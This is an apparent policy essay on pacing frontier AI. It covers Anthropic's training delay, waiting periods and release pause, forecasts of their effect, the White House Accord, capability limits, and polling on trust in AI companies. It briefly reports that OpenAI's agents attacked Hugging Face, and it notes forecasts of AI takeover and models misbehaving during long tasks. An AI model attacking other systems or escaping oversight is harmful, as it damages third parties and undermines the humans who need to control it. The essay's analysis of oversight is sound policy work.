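Testing a new model for dangerous capabilities is like reviewing a drug. Testers can always try another technique, so they have to judge when they have done enough. Everyone can see whether they met the deadline, but poor work may stay hidden for years. In Downing and colleagues' sample, the median time from a drug's approval to its first safety event was 4.2 years. Most frontier models will have several successors long before then, so developers may never learn which of their tests were too hasty.

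AI companies also have a stronger reason to rush than the FDA, which doesn't sell the drugs it approves. The launch date is often the most powerful deadline at an AI company. When OpenAI reportedly cut its testing time from months to days, the pressure came from competition, not from a promise to publish safety results on time. Dropping safety deadlines would leave that pressure in place, and a company might test less.

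A better rule would set minimum standards for the tests as well as a date, and delay the launch if the company had not met them. As with Project Zero's incomplete fixes, a poor evaluation published on time would still be overdue. Someone outside the company should check the work, since a company that wants to launch could otherwise declare inadequate tests complete.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that regulators put some drugs approved during busy periods in a "holding tank" for a second review before final approval. AI companies could similarly repeat any rushed tests before releasing a model widely. A second check after release would also be useful for models that run on the company's own computers, because the company could still restrict them. It would help much less once the public had downloaded a model's weights.

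## How much time would waiting periods and delayed training buy?

Governance can catch up with AI models if testers and lawmakers work faster, or if companies develop models more slowly. Supporters of slower development call it pacing. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, defines pacing as moderating when AI above a specified capability level is developed, in one country or internationally. A company could therefore keep selling and improving weaker models while holding back stronger ones.

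### From the July statement to the White House Accord

The "Pacing the Frontier" petition came out in July 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, according to a headline from The Information listed in The AI Daily Brief. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They did not ask for a slowdown, so a company could endorse the petition without delaying anything.

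Amodei went further in his September essay. He argued that even an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He proposed three steps:

- AI companies give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees.
- Democratic governments and the industry work together to govern the pace of AI.
- The United States seeks cooperation with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls.

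Anthropic took the first step on its own by bringing in embedded evaluators, starting with METR. The evaluators judge whether a company's safety practices are adequate and whether its controls work as described. They don't slow AI development themselves, but a government would struggle to enforce a limit on training or internal use if nobody outside the company could observe those activities.

The White House chose self-regulation. On September 29, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. As webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reports, each company has to put four layers of control in place:

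- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking other systems.
- An internal team checks that those controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
- An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord sets no date for any of the four layers, so nobody could show that a company was late in carrying it out. The companies also agreed to meet "on a regular basis" to update their safety standards, but didn't say how often. Nothing in the accord limits how fast they can develop models. Trump called it morally binding, but Mascellino (2026) points out in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it creates no new regulatory requirements.

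Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, treated the job as done. In November, Amodei wrote that the accord had called for steps similar to his embedded evaluators. That reading is generous, because the accord requires an outside evaluator but doesn't mention employee-like access. A company could probably comply by letting an auditor visit once a year.

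### Anthropic's three measures

On November 30, Amodei announced three restrictions on Anthropic's own work.

| Measure | What Anthropic holds back | What can continue | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training delay | Pretraining of its next model, planned for November | Smaller-scale research and sales of current models | January 2027 at the earliest |
| Waiting period | Use of each new frontier model for research on making future models more capable | The same research with older models, and other uses of the new one | 14 days after training |
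| Release pause | General release of new frontier models | Internal use and sales of current models | When Anthropic's misuse filters improve, with no date |

The training delay lasts at least six weeks. Amodei wrote that Anthropic needed the time mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that more than 100 technical employees are moving from teams that work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running finished models) to projects that include alignment. The reassignment partly answers Steven Adler's worry that companies would slow down without using the time for safety.

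Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. The length of the delay therefore depends partly on Anthropic's judgment of its own progress.

During the 14-day waiting period, Anthropic's staff could still use a new model for safety research or ordinary office work. Anthropic also has to decide which models advance the frontier and when their training has ended, which isn't obvious if the company keeps updating a model.

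*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the release pause as a way to help safety measures keep up with development. The pause ends when the filters are good enough, which could take a week or a year. It may not have delayed a release yet. Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 on November 9, and its recent pace was about one model every ten weeks, so the next would have been due in mid-January.

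A release pause also does less than the other two measures to slow AI research. It protects the public from misuse of a new model, but Anthropic's researchers can still use that model internally after the 14 days. A pause of months would widen the gap between the models Anthropic uses and the ones outsiders can examine.

### The waiting period Amodei wants in law

In his November essay, Amodei outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. Recursive self-improvement means using AI models to build better AI models. Amodei points out that companies have done this for years in mundane ways, such as having a model write code that filters training data. He thinks it would be dangerous to let models build generation after generation of successors without human intervention or understanding.

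He proposes a speed limit under which a company would wait 60–90 days before using a new model to improve future ones. He compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor from growing too fast. Each new model can speed up work on the next one, and the wait would add a pause each time.

Amodei also wants the government to have the power to block the training and internal use of dangerous models, as well as their release. States could go further than the federal law in most areas, and complying with it would not protect a company from lawsuits, according to quotations in Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026).

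A law would have to define exactly when the wait starts. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes starting it when an auditor receives a hash from the company, which is a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights. If the company changed the weights, the hash would no longer match, so it could not test one version and then use another.

The minimum wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90 because some problems take longer to find in more capable models. For example, a model may misbehave only during very long tasks or when many copies work together. During the wait, the company could use that version only for safety testing. This is much stricter than Anthropic's experiment, which allows every use except capabilities research.

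The proposal would let the company continue training during the wait. If the law stopped training too, researchers could still invent better methods, and progress might jump when training resumed. Companies would also have a reason to submit fewer versions for testing, since each one would stop their work. In an emergency, the auditor could approve early use of one specific version, for instance to counter a model that was already causing damage.

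### Why six 14-day waits add up to less than 84 days

The mathematician Olle Häggström made a simple calculation of what Anthropic's waiting period could achieve. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the point where Anthropic can no longer stop its AI. With a 14-day wait for each generation, the total is:

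6 × 14 = 84 days

He calls these assumptions optimistic. Six generations may be too many, and the calculation also depends on the company making no progress during the waits. In practice, its researchers can keep working with the previous model.

Suppose research would go 1.5 times as fast with the new model as with the old one. In a 14-day wait, the researchers do as much as they could have done in 14 ÷ 1.5 = 9.3 days with the new model. The wait costs them 4.7 days, not 14. In general:

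days lost = length of wait × (1 − old research speed ÷ new research speed)

| How much each new model speeds up research | Lost in one 14-day wait | Lost in six 14-day waits | Lost in six 60-day waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 2.8 days | 17 days | 72 days |
| 1.5 times | 4.7 days | 28 days | 120 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 42 days | 180 days |
| No research possible during the wait | 14 days | 84 days | 360 days |

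These figures are only illustrative, but they support Amodei's comparison with a control rod. A waiting period slows research only a little when a new model is hardly better than the old one, but slows it much more when each model makes research far faster, which is when self-improvement is most likely to get out of control.

Under a 90-day wait, a company that finished a new frontier model every ten weeks would still be waiting to use one model when it completed the next, so its researchers would sometimes be using a model two generations behind its newest.

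### What the forecasting models estimate

The AI Futures Project used a computer model of AI progress to estimate how long waiting periods and delayed training would postpone two milestones. The first is a Superhuman AI Researcher, which is as good at AI research as the top humans and can fully automate it. The second is a Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which can automate nearly all white-collar work. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the AI Futures Project's latest model to estimate the delay to superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people.

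| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week training delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superhuman AI Researcher | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60–90-day wait | Superhuman AI Researcher | About 2 months | Lifland |
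| 60–90-day wait | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | About 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

Lifland stresses that his figures for the 60–90-day wait are medians of wide distributions. He also makes what he calls a generous assumption, that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. Amodei's version covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities". If a company could use a series of modest upgrades immediately, the delay would be shorter.

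The 14-day estimates assume the wait stays in place throughout the period of rapid self-improvement, but Anthropic has promised only an experiment. If Anthropic waits while a rival doesn't, the rival may reach the milestones first.

The two sets of estimates are consistent, but they come from the same group's modeling, so neither independently confirms the other. Both depend on how much AI speeds up AI research, which METR could estimate only roughly, even with access to Anthropic's internal data.

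Longer waits have diminishing returns in these results. Gould and Bostock's 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 2.6 days for each day of waiting, and their 60-day wait by 2.1. At the lower rate, delaying superintelligence by a year would take a wait of almost six months, and probably longer. Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's current proposals would not buy the "extra year or two" he wrote about in September. His plan does let an agency lengthen the wait, however. The AI Futures Project has discussed a much stricter rule that would bar companies from using an AI for AI research until nine months after it was trained.

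The training delay has such a small effect because Anthropic's staff can continue their research during it, then use the improved methods when pretraining begins. Lifland thinks the estimate of two to three days is slightly too low, but even double that would be less than a week.

The training delay can still be useful, since Anthropic's stated aim was to prepare better for one particular model. Even if dangerous capabilities arrive only days later, its security staff get at least six more weeks before there are any new weights to steal. The 2–3 day figure measures how much the delay slows AI progress and doesn't capture how much safer the next model will be.

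### Are the waits too short?

Häggström finds the 14-day offer so inadequate that it nearly leaves him speechless. He compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon who offers to slow from 90 to 85 kilometers an hour but ought to stop. He also objects that Amodei wants a law requiring 60–90-day waits but won't adopt them at Anthropic unless competitors do the same. In his view, a company that might destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its rivals do.

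Some forecasts make the waits look very short. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and has called for a pause until alignment and security are much better. If he is right, Gould and Bostock's 37 days would add only 10 to 20 percent to the time left.

Amodei replies that the 14 days are a small first step and that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. He believes companies can build AI safely and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Lifland, who wants AI research to pause as soon as possible, still considers the 14-day wait worthwhile. He considers the delay "non-negligible" and thinks it lets the company practice a technique it may need on a larger scale.

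The disagreement is largely about how long the missing safety work will take. Six weeks is useful for fixing known weaknesses in the systems that store a model's weights, but makes almost no difference if researchers need years to learn how to align superintelligent AI, as Lifland expects. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small", but companies would have to identify those choices in time.

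### Would rivals or China gain?

A company that waits alone may lose ground to companies that don't. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He adds that US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is roughly 12 to 23 percent of a 6-to-12-month lead.

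A law that made every US company wait would solve part of this problem. Anthropic's US rivals would have no advantage, and Häggström's complaint about its refusal to wait longer on its own would matter less. But the law would not bind Chinese companies. If 60-day waits delayed American superintelligence by 126 days and didn't affect China, they would use up a third to two-thirds of a 6-to-12-month US lead.

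Amodei argues that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and that it has other ways to slow China down. Mowshowitz agrees and supports the three bills Amodei recommends for this purpose. The argument supports a short wait better than a long one. If the lead is only six months, a year's delay would be far too long unless China slowed down too.

Lifland accepts this and concludes that the United States needs an international agreement. He thinks an early pause in American AI research would show China that the US was serious about negotiating. If the talks failed because China was determined to race, he would have the US resume development as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down. This plan relies heavily on the US knowing how close China is. The US could lose the race if it overestimated its lead, and it would give up time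 for safety work if it underestimated it.

### Do companies slow down for the publicity?

Amodei openly uses Anthropic's good reputation as part of a strategy he calls a "Race to the Top". When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few people tell them this, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

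Critics can reasonably object that Anthropic gains this advantage as soon as it announces a delay, whether or not the delay makes anyone safer. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Basu reports that its leaked prospectus laid out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion. Mowshowitz adds that job candidates may praise a safety practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which could mislead other companies about how much the practice matters to recruits.

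But a delay that benefits a company can also hurt it. Moving more than 100 technical employees away from work on capabilities is expensive. If the good publicity persuades rivals to adopt their own waiting periods, the waits will do more good. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company, and sometimes doesn't.

A more serious problem is that outsiders can't easily check the promises. They don't know whether Anthropic was ready to start pretraining in November, or whether an engineer will use a new model for capabilities research on the tenth day. For now the public must rely mostly on Anthropic's word, but an embedded evaluator could check the training plans and the records of who used the model, then publish the findings.

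### OpenAI's proposed limits on capability

*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI called for guardrails on the same day as Amodei. OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before going past a limit, and the limits would change over time. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

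The proposed capability limit works like the triggers in safety frameworks, except that all the companies would use the same triggers. A waiting period ends after a fixed number of days even if the tests have gone badly, while a capability limit stays in place until the safeguards are ready. To use such a limit, though, the companies have to agree on how to measure capability.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model always gives the correct next word a one-in-four chance, its perplexity is 4. Lower perplexity means better predictions. Perplexity is a single number that evaluators can calculate quickly without designing new tasks for each model.

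On December 4, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published the company's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but he criticized the measure in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He argued that it misses much of what makes a model capable, that companies could easily game it, and that it would push them toward more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at writing software or breaking into computers without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A company could therefore stay within the limit while its models became far more dangerous.

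Kaplan criticizes the measure, but the companies could still agree on limits with a better one, such as secret tests that outside evaluators run. These tests would be harder to game, but evaluators would have to keep writing new ones as models mastered the old ones.

Lifland doubts that rules based on capability thresholds and matching safeguards are the best way to pace AI for now. He thinks disputes over whether a model is safe enough are unavoidable given the current state of risk assessment. The AI Futures Project prefers to cap the computing power companies use for AI research. An evaluator can measure computing power without judging how dangerous a model is, but a company could still make fast progress under a cap if its AI found more efficient methods.

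## Do published timelines build public trust?

Public trust in a company may not match its trustworthiness, which is whether it does what it says. A company could win trust by announcing an impressive deadline, then miss it after everyone has stopped paying attention. Another could meet every deadline without the public noticing. Published timelines help the public only if people come to trust companies that keep their promises more than those that don't.

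Searches of the web and research preprints found no study that directly tested whether dated AI safety promises change public trust. One may exist, but for now the evidence is indirect.

### How much do people trust AI companies?

AI companies start with very little public trust. In August 2026, Amodei called the public's negative view of AI "fundamentally a crisis of trust" and doubted that a marketing campaign would fix it (quoted in Willison, 2026).

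Anthropic (2026) published a YouGov survey of 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over, conducted in November and December 2025. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) is a June 2026 survey of 1,690 US adults, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a national poll of adults from September 2026.

| Poll | Question | AI companies | Alternatives |
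|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Whom do you trust to make decisions about how AI is developed and used? | 15% | Independent experts 43%, federal government 20% |
| Verasight | Whom do you trust more to judge the safety of AI models? | Anthropic 14% | US government 30% |
| Verasight | Who should have the final say in a dispute over AI safety? | 15% | US government 49% |
| Quinnipiac | How much do you trust the leaders of AI companies? | A lot 3%, some 21% | None offered |

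The questions are paraphrased from the pollsters' reports. AI companies came last among the institutions in Anthropic's survey, and Anthropic had no obvious reason to exaggerate that result. The Verasight comparison is less general because Anthropic and the government were in a public dispute over a new model at the time. In that comparison, 56 percent of respondents favored neither side.

Verasight also asked about the regulations that AI companies propose. Only 9 percent of people thought these were genuine attempts to protect the public, while 43 percent thought they were mainly meant to benefit the companies. People might be just as suspicious of a company's list of safety goals, but Verasight didn't ask about one.

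Legal requirements are much more popular. In the same poll, 89 percent wanted the law to make companies disclose safety test results for their most powerful systems, and the same share wanted compulsory reviews by independent third parties. Quinnipiac also found that 86 percent supported requiring companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 66 percent wanted more regulation in October, six points more than in December 2025.

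People are less sure which outsiders should do the checking. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites polling in which Americans preferred evaluation by independent experts to both self-assessment and direct government testing. That fits the 43 percent for independent experts in Anthropic's survey. But when Just Capital's *People Worry AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026) asked who should monitor AI safety, the most popular answer, a federal agency like the FDA, got only 23 percent. An industry coalition got 18 percent, and 20 percent weren't sure. The answers depend a lot on which options the pollster offers.

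### Why a poll trend can't show what a timeline did

The 15 percent from late 2025 and the 24 percent from September 2026 do not show that trust rose after Anthropic published its Roadmap. The first question was about making decisions on AI, the second was about trust in company leaders, and the polls used different samples and answer choices.

Repeating the same question would solve only part of the problem, because other events can also affect attitudes. Gallup (2026) found that American attitudes toward AI improved for two years and then cooled in 2026, especially among young adults. The Roadmap came out that February, but so did the policy in which Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. People were also worried about their jobs, and many of those polled had probably never heard of the Roadmap.

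Comparing companies would be better. Suppose trust in Anthropic fell by 3 points over a year while trust in a rival without a roadmap fell by 8. The 5-point difference could be the effect of the Roadmap, but only if trust in both companies would otherwise have changed by the same amount. If the rival's agents had hacked another company that summer, this assumption would be wrong. To isolate the effect of a timeline, researchers need to choose at random who learns about it.

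### Pauses, explanations and outside standards

Just Capital came closest to asking whether a safety promise would increase trust. On August 18, 2026, it surveyed 1,000 US adults online about pausing or slowing AI development to allow more careful evaluation of each new model. The idea had 72 percent support, and 51 percent said a pause would increase their trust in AI companies. But only 18 percent said it would increase their trust a lot, and 33 percent said a little. Even among opponents of a pause, 31 percent said it would increase their trust.

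These people were predicting their own reactions to a hypothetical pause, which is much weaker evidence than a measured change in trust. The sample was not random, so Just Capital could not calculate a margin of error. A pause is also a much bigger sacrifice than publishing a timeline. Of those who said a pause would make no difference, 43 percent explained that it would not change their distrust of AI, so some people may be very hard to win over with any promise.

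*Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies* (Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho, 2025) reports a February 2024 experiment in which 600 people in Singapore read short descriptions of imaginary AI companies and rated how much they trusted each one. The descriptions varied in five features, each with three versions, which made 243 possible companies. Each person rated 40 of them, and the researchers discarded each person's first 13 ratings as practice.

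A company with the least favorable version of every feature got an estimated grade of about 2.9 points. These are the effects of improving one feature at a time:

| Change in the description | Effect on the grade |
|---|---|
| Full explanations of how its AI works, instead of none | +1.82 |
| Selective explanations, instead of none | +0.87 |
| Considers the benefits to society and uses customer feedback, instead of neither | +1.52 |
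| Follows international industry standards, instead of its own | +0.62 |
| Follows national industry standards, instead of its own | +0.47 |
| AI works in many complex environments, instead of only standard ones | +0.14 |

Full explanations increased trust about three times as much as international standards did. Outside standards still earned more trust than internal ones, with little difference between national and international standards. This suggests that a company might gain more trust from a timetable if someone else set the requirements.

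However, Prissé and colleagues presented every feature as a fact, such as that the company "provides full explanations". None of the descriptions mentioned a deadline or a record of keeping promises. A real timeline is a company's claim about the future, and readers have to decide whether to believe it. The researchers also recruited people through Telegram groups, and two-thirds of them had a university-level education, so the results may not apply to the general public.

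### How specialists and investors reacted to Anthropic

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause, and some people complained that it had made the promise look more binding than it was. GovAI reports that Anthropic had failed to correct this impression and that some people lost trust in its commitments. Williams and Freund thought Anthropic's ability to rebuild this trust would depend on whether it followed through on the new policy.

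They were less worried than others about the lost promise, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. People who had relied on the promise had more trust to lose. Both groups follow AI safety policies closely, so we can't infer from their reaction what the wider public thought, or whether it noticed. GovAI also doesn't estimate how many people in these groups lost trust.

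Some of Anthropic's critics object to the pace of its research more than to any broken promise. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 100 protesters gathered outside the company's San Francisco headquarters in November to call for a ban on recursive self-improvement. Days earlier, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Whatever dates Anthropic published, these critics might not trust it more until it stopped some of its research.

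Investors seemed to welcome the training delay. Anthropic's shares, which had started trading on the Nasdaq earlier in November, rose roughly 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement on November 30.

The rise in share price is weak evidence that investors trusted Anthropic more. Share prices depend on expected profits, so investors may have liked the delay because it might prevent an expensive accident, even if they had no opinion on whether Anthropic keeps its word. Rumors had also spread that weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. Anthropic had not confirmed them, but investors who believed them might have bought shares for that reason alone.

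To estimate the effect of an announcement, researchers usually subtract the return they would have expected on an ordinary day. This is hard for a company with less than a month of trading history. The opening price also doesn't show whether the gain lasted.

### What happened to corporate emissions targets

Companies have made dated promises about carbon emissions for much longer than about AI safety. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) covers 1,041 firms with emissions targets that ended in 2020. It includes only targets that ran for more than three years and covered most of a firm's emissions from its own operations or from the energy it bought.

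A target counted as failed if the firm was still reporting on it in 2021 but had not met it. An unmet target counted as disappeared if the firm had stopped reporting on it before 2021.

| Outcome | Firms | Firms with a press release on the outcome | Firms with media coverage of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achieved | 633 (60.8%) | 12 | 48 |
| Failed | 88 (8.5%) | 0 | 3 |
| Disappeared | 320 (30.7%) | 0 | 0 |

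For every firm that openly failed to meet its target, more than three let theirs disappear. For example, Finland's national airline, Finnair, left its 2020 target out of its financial statements when the year arrived and had set new targets for 2025 and 2045, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025).

Among the disappeared targets whose results Jiang and colleagues could calculate from reported emissions, firms would have missed 63 percent. Some firms replaced a dropped target with a more ambitious one, so a disappearance doesn't always mean that the firm was failing to meet its target. Only 15 percent of the disappearances happened in 2020, so the pandemic doesn't explain most of them.

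When firms announced targets, media sentiment about them improved, and so did their environmental scores from two rating providers. The stock market did not react significantly. When firms missed their targets, Jiang and colleagues found no significant change in their share prices, media sentiment, environmental scores or the number of environmental proposals from shareholders. Jiang and colleagues describe this as an opportunity for a "free lunch". With only 88 firms that missed their targets, the study could have overlooked small penalties, but it found no sign of a large one.

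FedEx and Kraft Heinz were exceptions. Both admitted missing their targets, and news headlines mentioned the failures. Their shares then did about 4 and 6 percent worse than expected over roughly two weeks of trading, and both faced environmental proposals from shareholders the following year. Two cases can't prove that the headlines caused this. But all three failures that the media covered were at firms that had admitted them, so journalists may punish honest firms and miss silent ones.

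An AI company that admits its shortfalls, as Anthropic does in its Roadmap log, could face the same problem. But a leading AI company would probably find it harder to drop a public goal unnoticed than the average firm in the emissions study did, because there are only a few such companies and watchdog groups keep copies of their promises.

Disclosure laws may not be enough to stop firms from dropping their targets. Firms in countries with mandatory environmental disclosure dropped theirs more often than firms elsewhere, perhaps because they were under more pressure and wanted to avoid failing openly. Jiang and colleagues suggest that firms announce their results on set dates, as they do with earnings. A similar rule for AI safety goals would make it noticeable when a developer reported nothing on the announced day.

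The study measured the reactions of journalists, investors and rating providers, but not what ordinary people believed about the firms. It is therefore better evidence of weak accountability than of public trust.

### Broken promises in a money game

*Promises and lies* (Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow, 2006) measured how people respond when someone lets them down. Its 262 participants, nearly all aged 19 to 22, played seven rounds of a game with what they thought was a real partner. In each round, a participant could keep $6 or pass it to the partner. If passed, the money tripled to $18, and the partner decided how much to return. Passing was therefore a sign of trust, and it closely matched how much participants said they trusted their partner.

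The researchers controlled the partner's choices, returning nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in every later round. Participants saw these choices even if they had kept their money. Half of them had first received false messages saying that the partner would return $12. Before the third round, some participants got a promise that the partner would always return $9, some got an apology, some got both and some got neither.

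The results were:

- **Promise without earlier lies:** The promise raised the chance of passing in the third round by 58 percentage points. After several rounds of good behavior, it made no difference, because participants who had received no promise trusted the partner just as much.
- **Promise after lies:** The promise raised the chance of passing in the third round by only about 7 points.
- **Lies without a later promise or apology:** The lies lowered the estimated long-term chance of passing by 37 points, even though the partner behaved well from the third round on.
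- **Apology:** It had no significant effect on passing, although the researchers note that it included no explanation or offer to make up for the loss.

The false messages worked at first, raising the chance of passing in the second round by 35 percentage points even though the partner had already broken one promise. A company could likewise benefit for a while from publishing an unrealistic deadline.

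Promises also affected participants' stated trust for longer than they affected behavior. Among participants who had not received false messages, average trust at the end was 4.8 out of 7 with a promise and 3.5 without one, even though both groups had become about equally willing to pass. A survey about AI companies could therefore find an effect on stated trust that doesn't carry over to people's decisions.

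The experiment didn't test an honest promise that turns out to be too optimistic, which is the case that matters most for safety timelines. The partner either lied or made no promise before the first two rounds. If a company misses a deadline because the work was harder than expected, people may forgive it more easily than they would a liar, provided they believe the explanation. The experiment also didn't test a promise that the partner openly changed before it was due.

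The game probably made trust easier to repair than it would be for an AI company, because participants saw their partner's good behavior every few minutes. Someone who stops paying attention to an AI company after a broken promise may never learn that the company kept later ones.

### A study that would answer the question

A good study would randomly divide people into four groups and show each a different description of the same company:

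| Group | What people read |
|---|---|
| No promise | A neutral description of the company and its models |
| Undated promise | The same description, plus a promise to build a particular safeguard |
| Dated promise | The same promise with a deadline |
| Dated promise with a check | The same promise and deadline, plus an independent reviewer who will publish the result |

The difference between the second and third groups would be the effect of the date. Without the second group, researchers might mistake the effect of simply promising a safeguard for an effect of the deadline.

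A few weeks later, the researchers would tell each person in the two dated groups one of four things, chosen at random: the company had met the deadline, postponed it in advance with a reason, missed it and admitted this, or quietly removed it from its website. Half of the first group would learn that the company had built the safeguard without having promised to. Comparing them with people who saw a kept promise would show whether the promise built any trust beyond what the finished work did. In the money game, the promise eventually made participants no more willing to pass money.

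To measure trust, researchers could borrow questions from *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025). Participants would rate their trust in AI companies from 1 to 7 and say whether they trust developers to "put safety over profits" and to control all current and future versions of an AI. Researchers should also ask how likely the company is to meet its next deadline, and offer participants a choice with real consequences, such as whether to use the company's chatbot for a task involving personal information. They should repeat these measures after a month or two, since a small boost in trust could fade quickly.

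Using an invented company would avoid spreading false claims about a real one, but people already have opinions about real companies. Support for a proposal can also depend on who makes it. When Verasight told a randomly chosen group that Senator Bernie Sanders was behind a plan to give the public half of AI companies' stock, 64 percent supported it, compared with 69 percent of those who weren't given his name.

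Researchers could therefore run a second study on real deadlines, such as those for Anthropic's pending Roadmap goals. They could tell a random half of a survey panel about each goal before its deadline, then tell the whole panel what happened after the deadline passes.

The sample would have to be large. Suppose 24 percent of people trust the company without a deadline, and researchers want an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise to 29 percent at the usual 5 percent significance level. With p₁ = 0.24 and p₂ = 0.29, the standard formula gives:

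people per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)² ≈ 1,220

Four groups would need almost 4,900 people in total. Detecting a rise of only two points would take about 7,400 people per group, and the second stage would need more because it divides the groups again.

The results would also help a company decide whether to publish a date. If a kept deadline raised trust by 2 points and a missed one lowered it by 6, the company would have to meet more than 75 percent of its deadlines to gain trust overall. A less reliable company would protect its reputation better by announcing safeguards only after it had finished them, but the public would have no date to hold it to.
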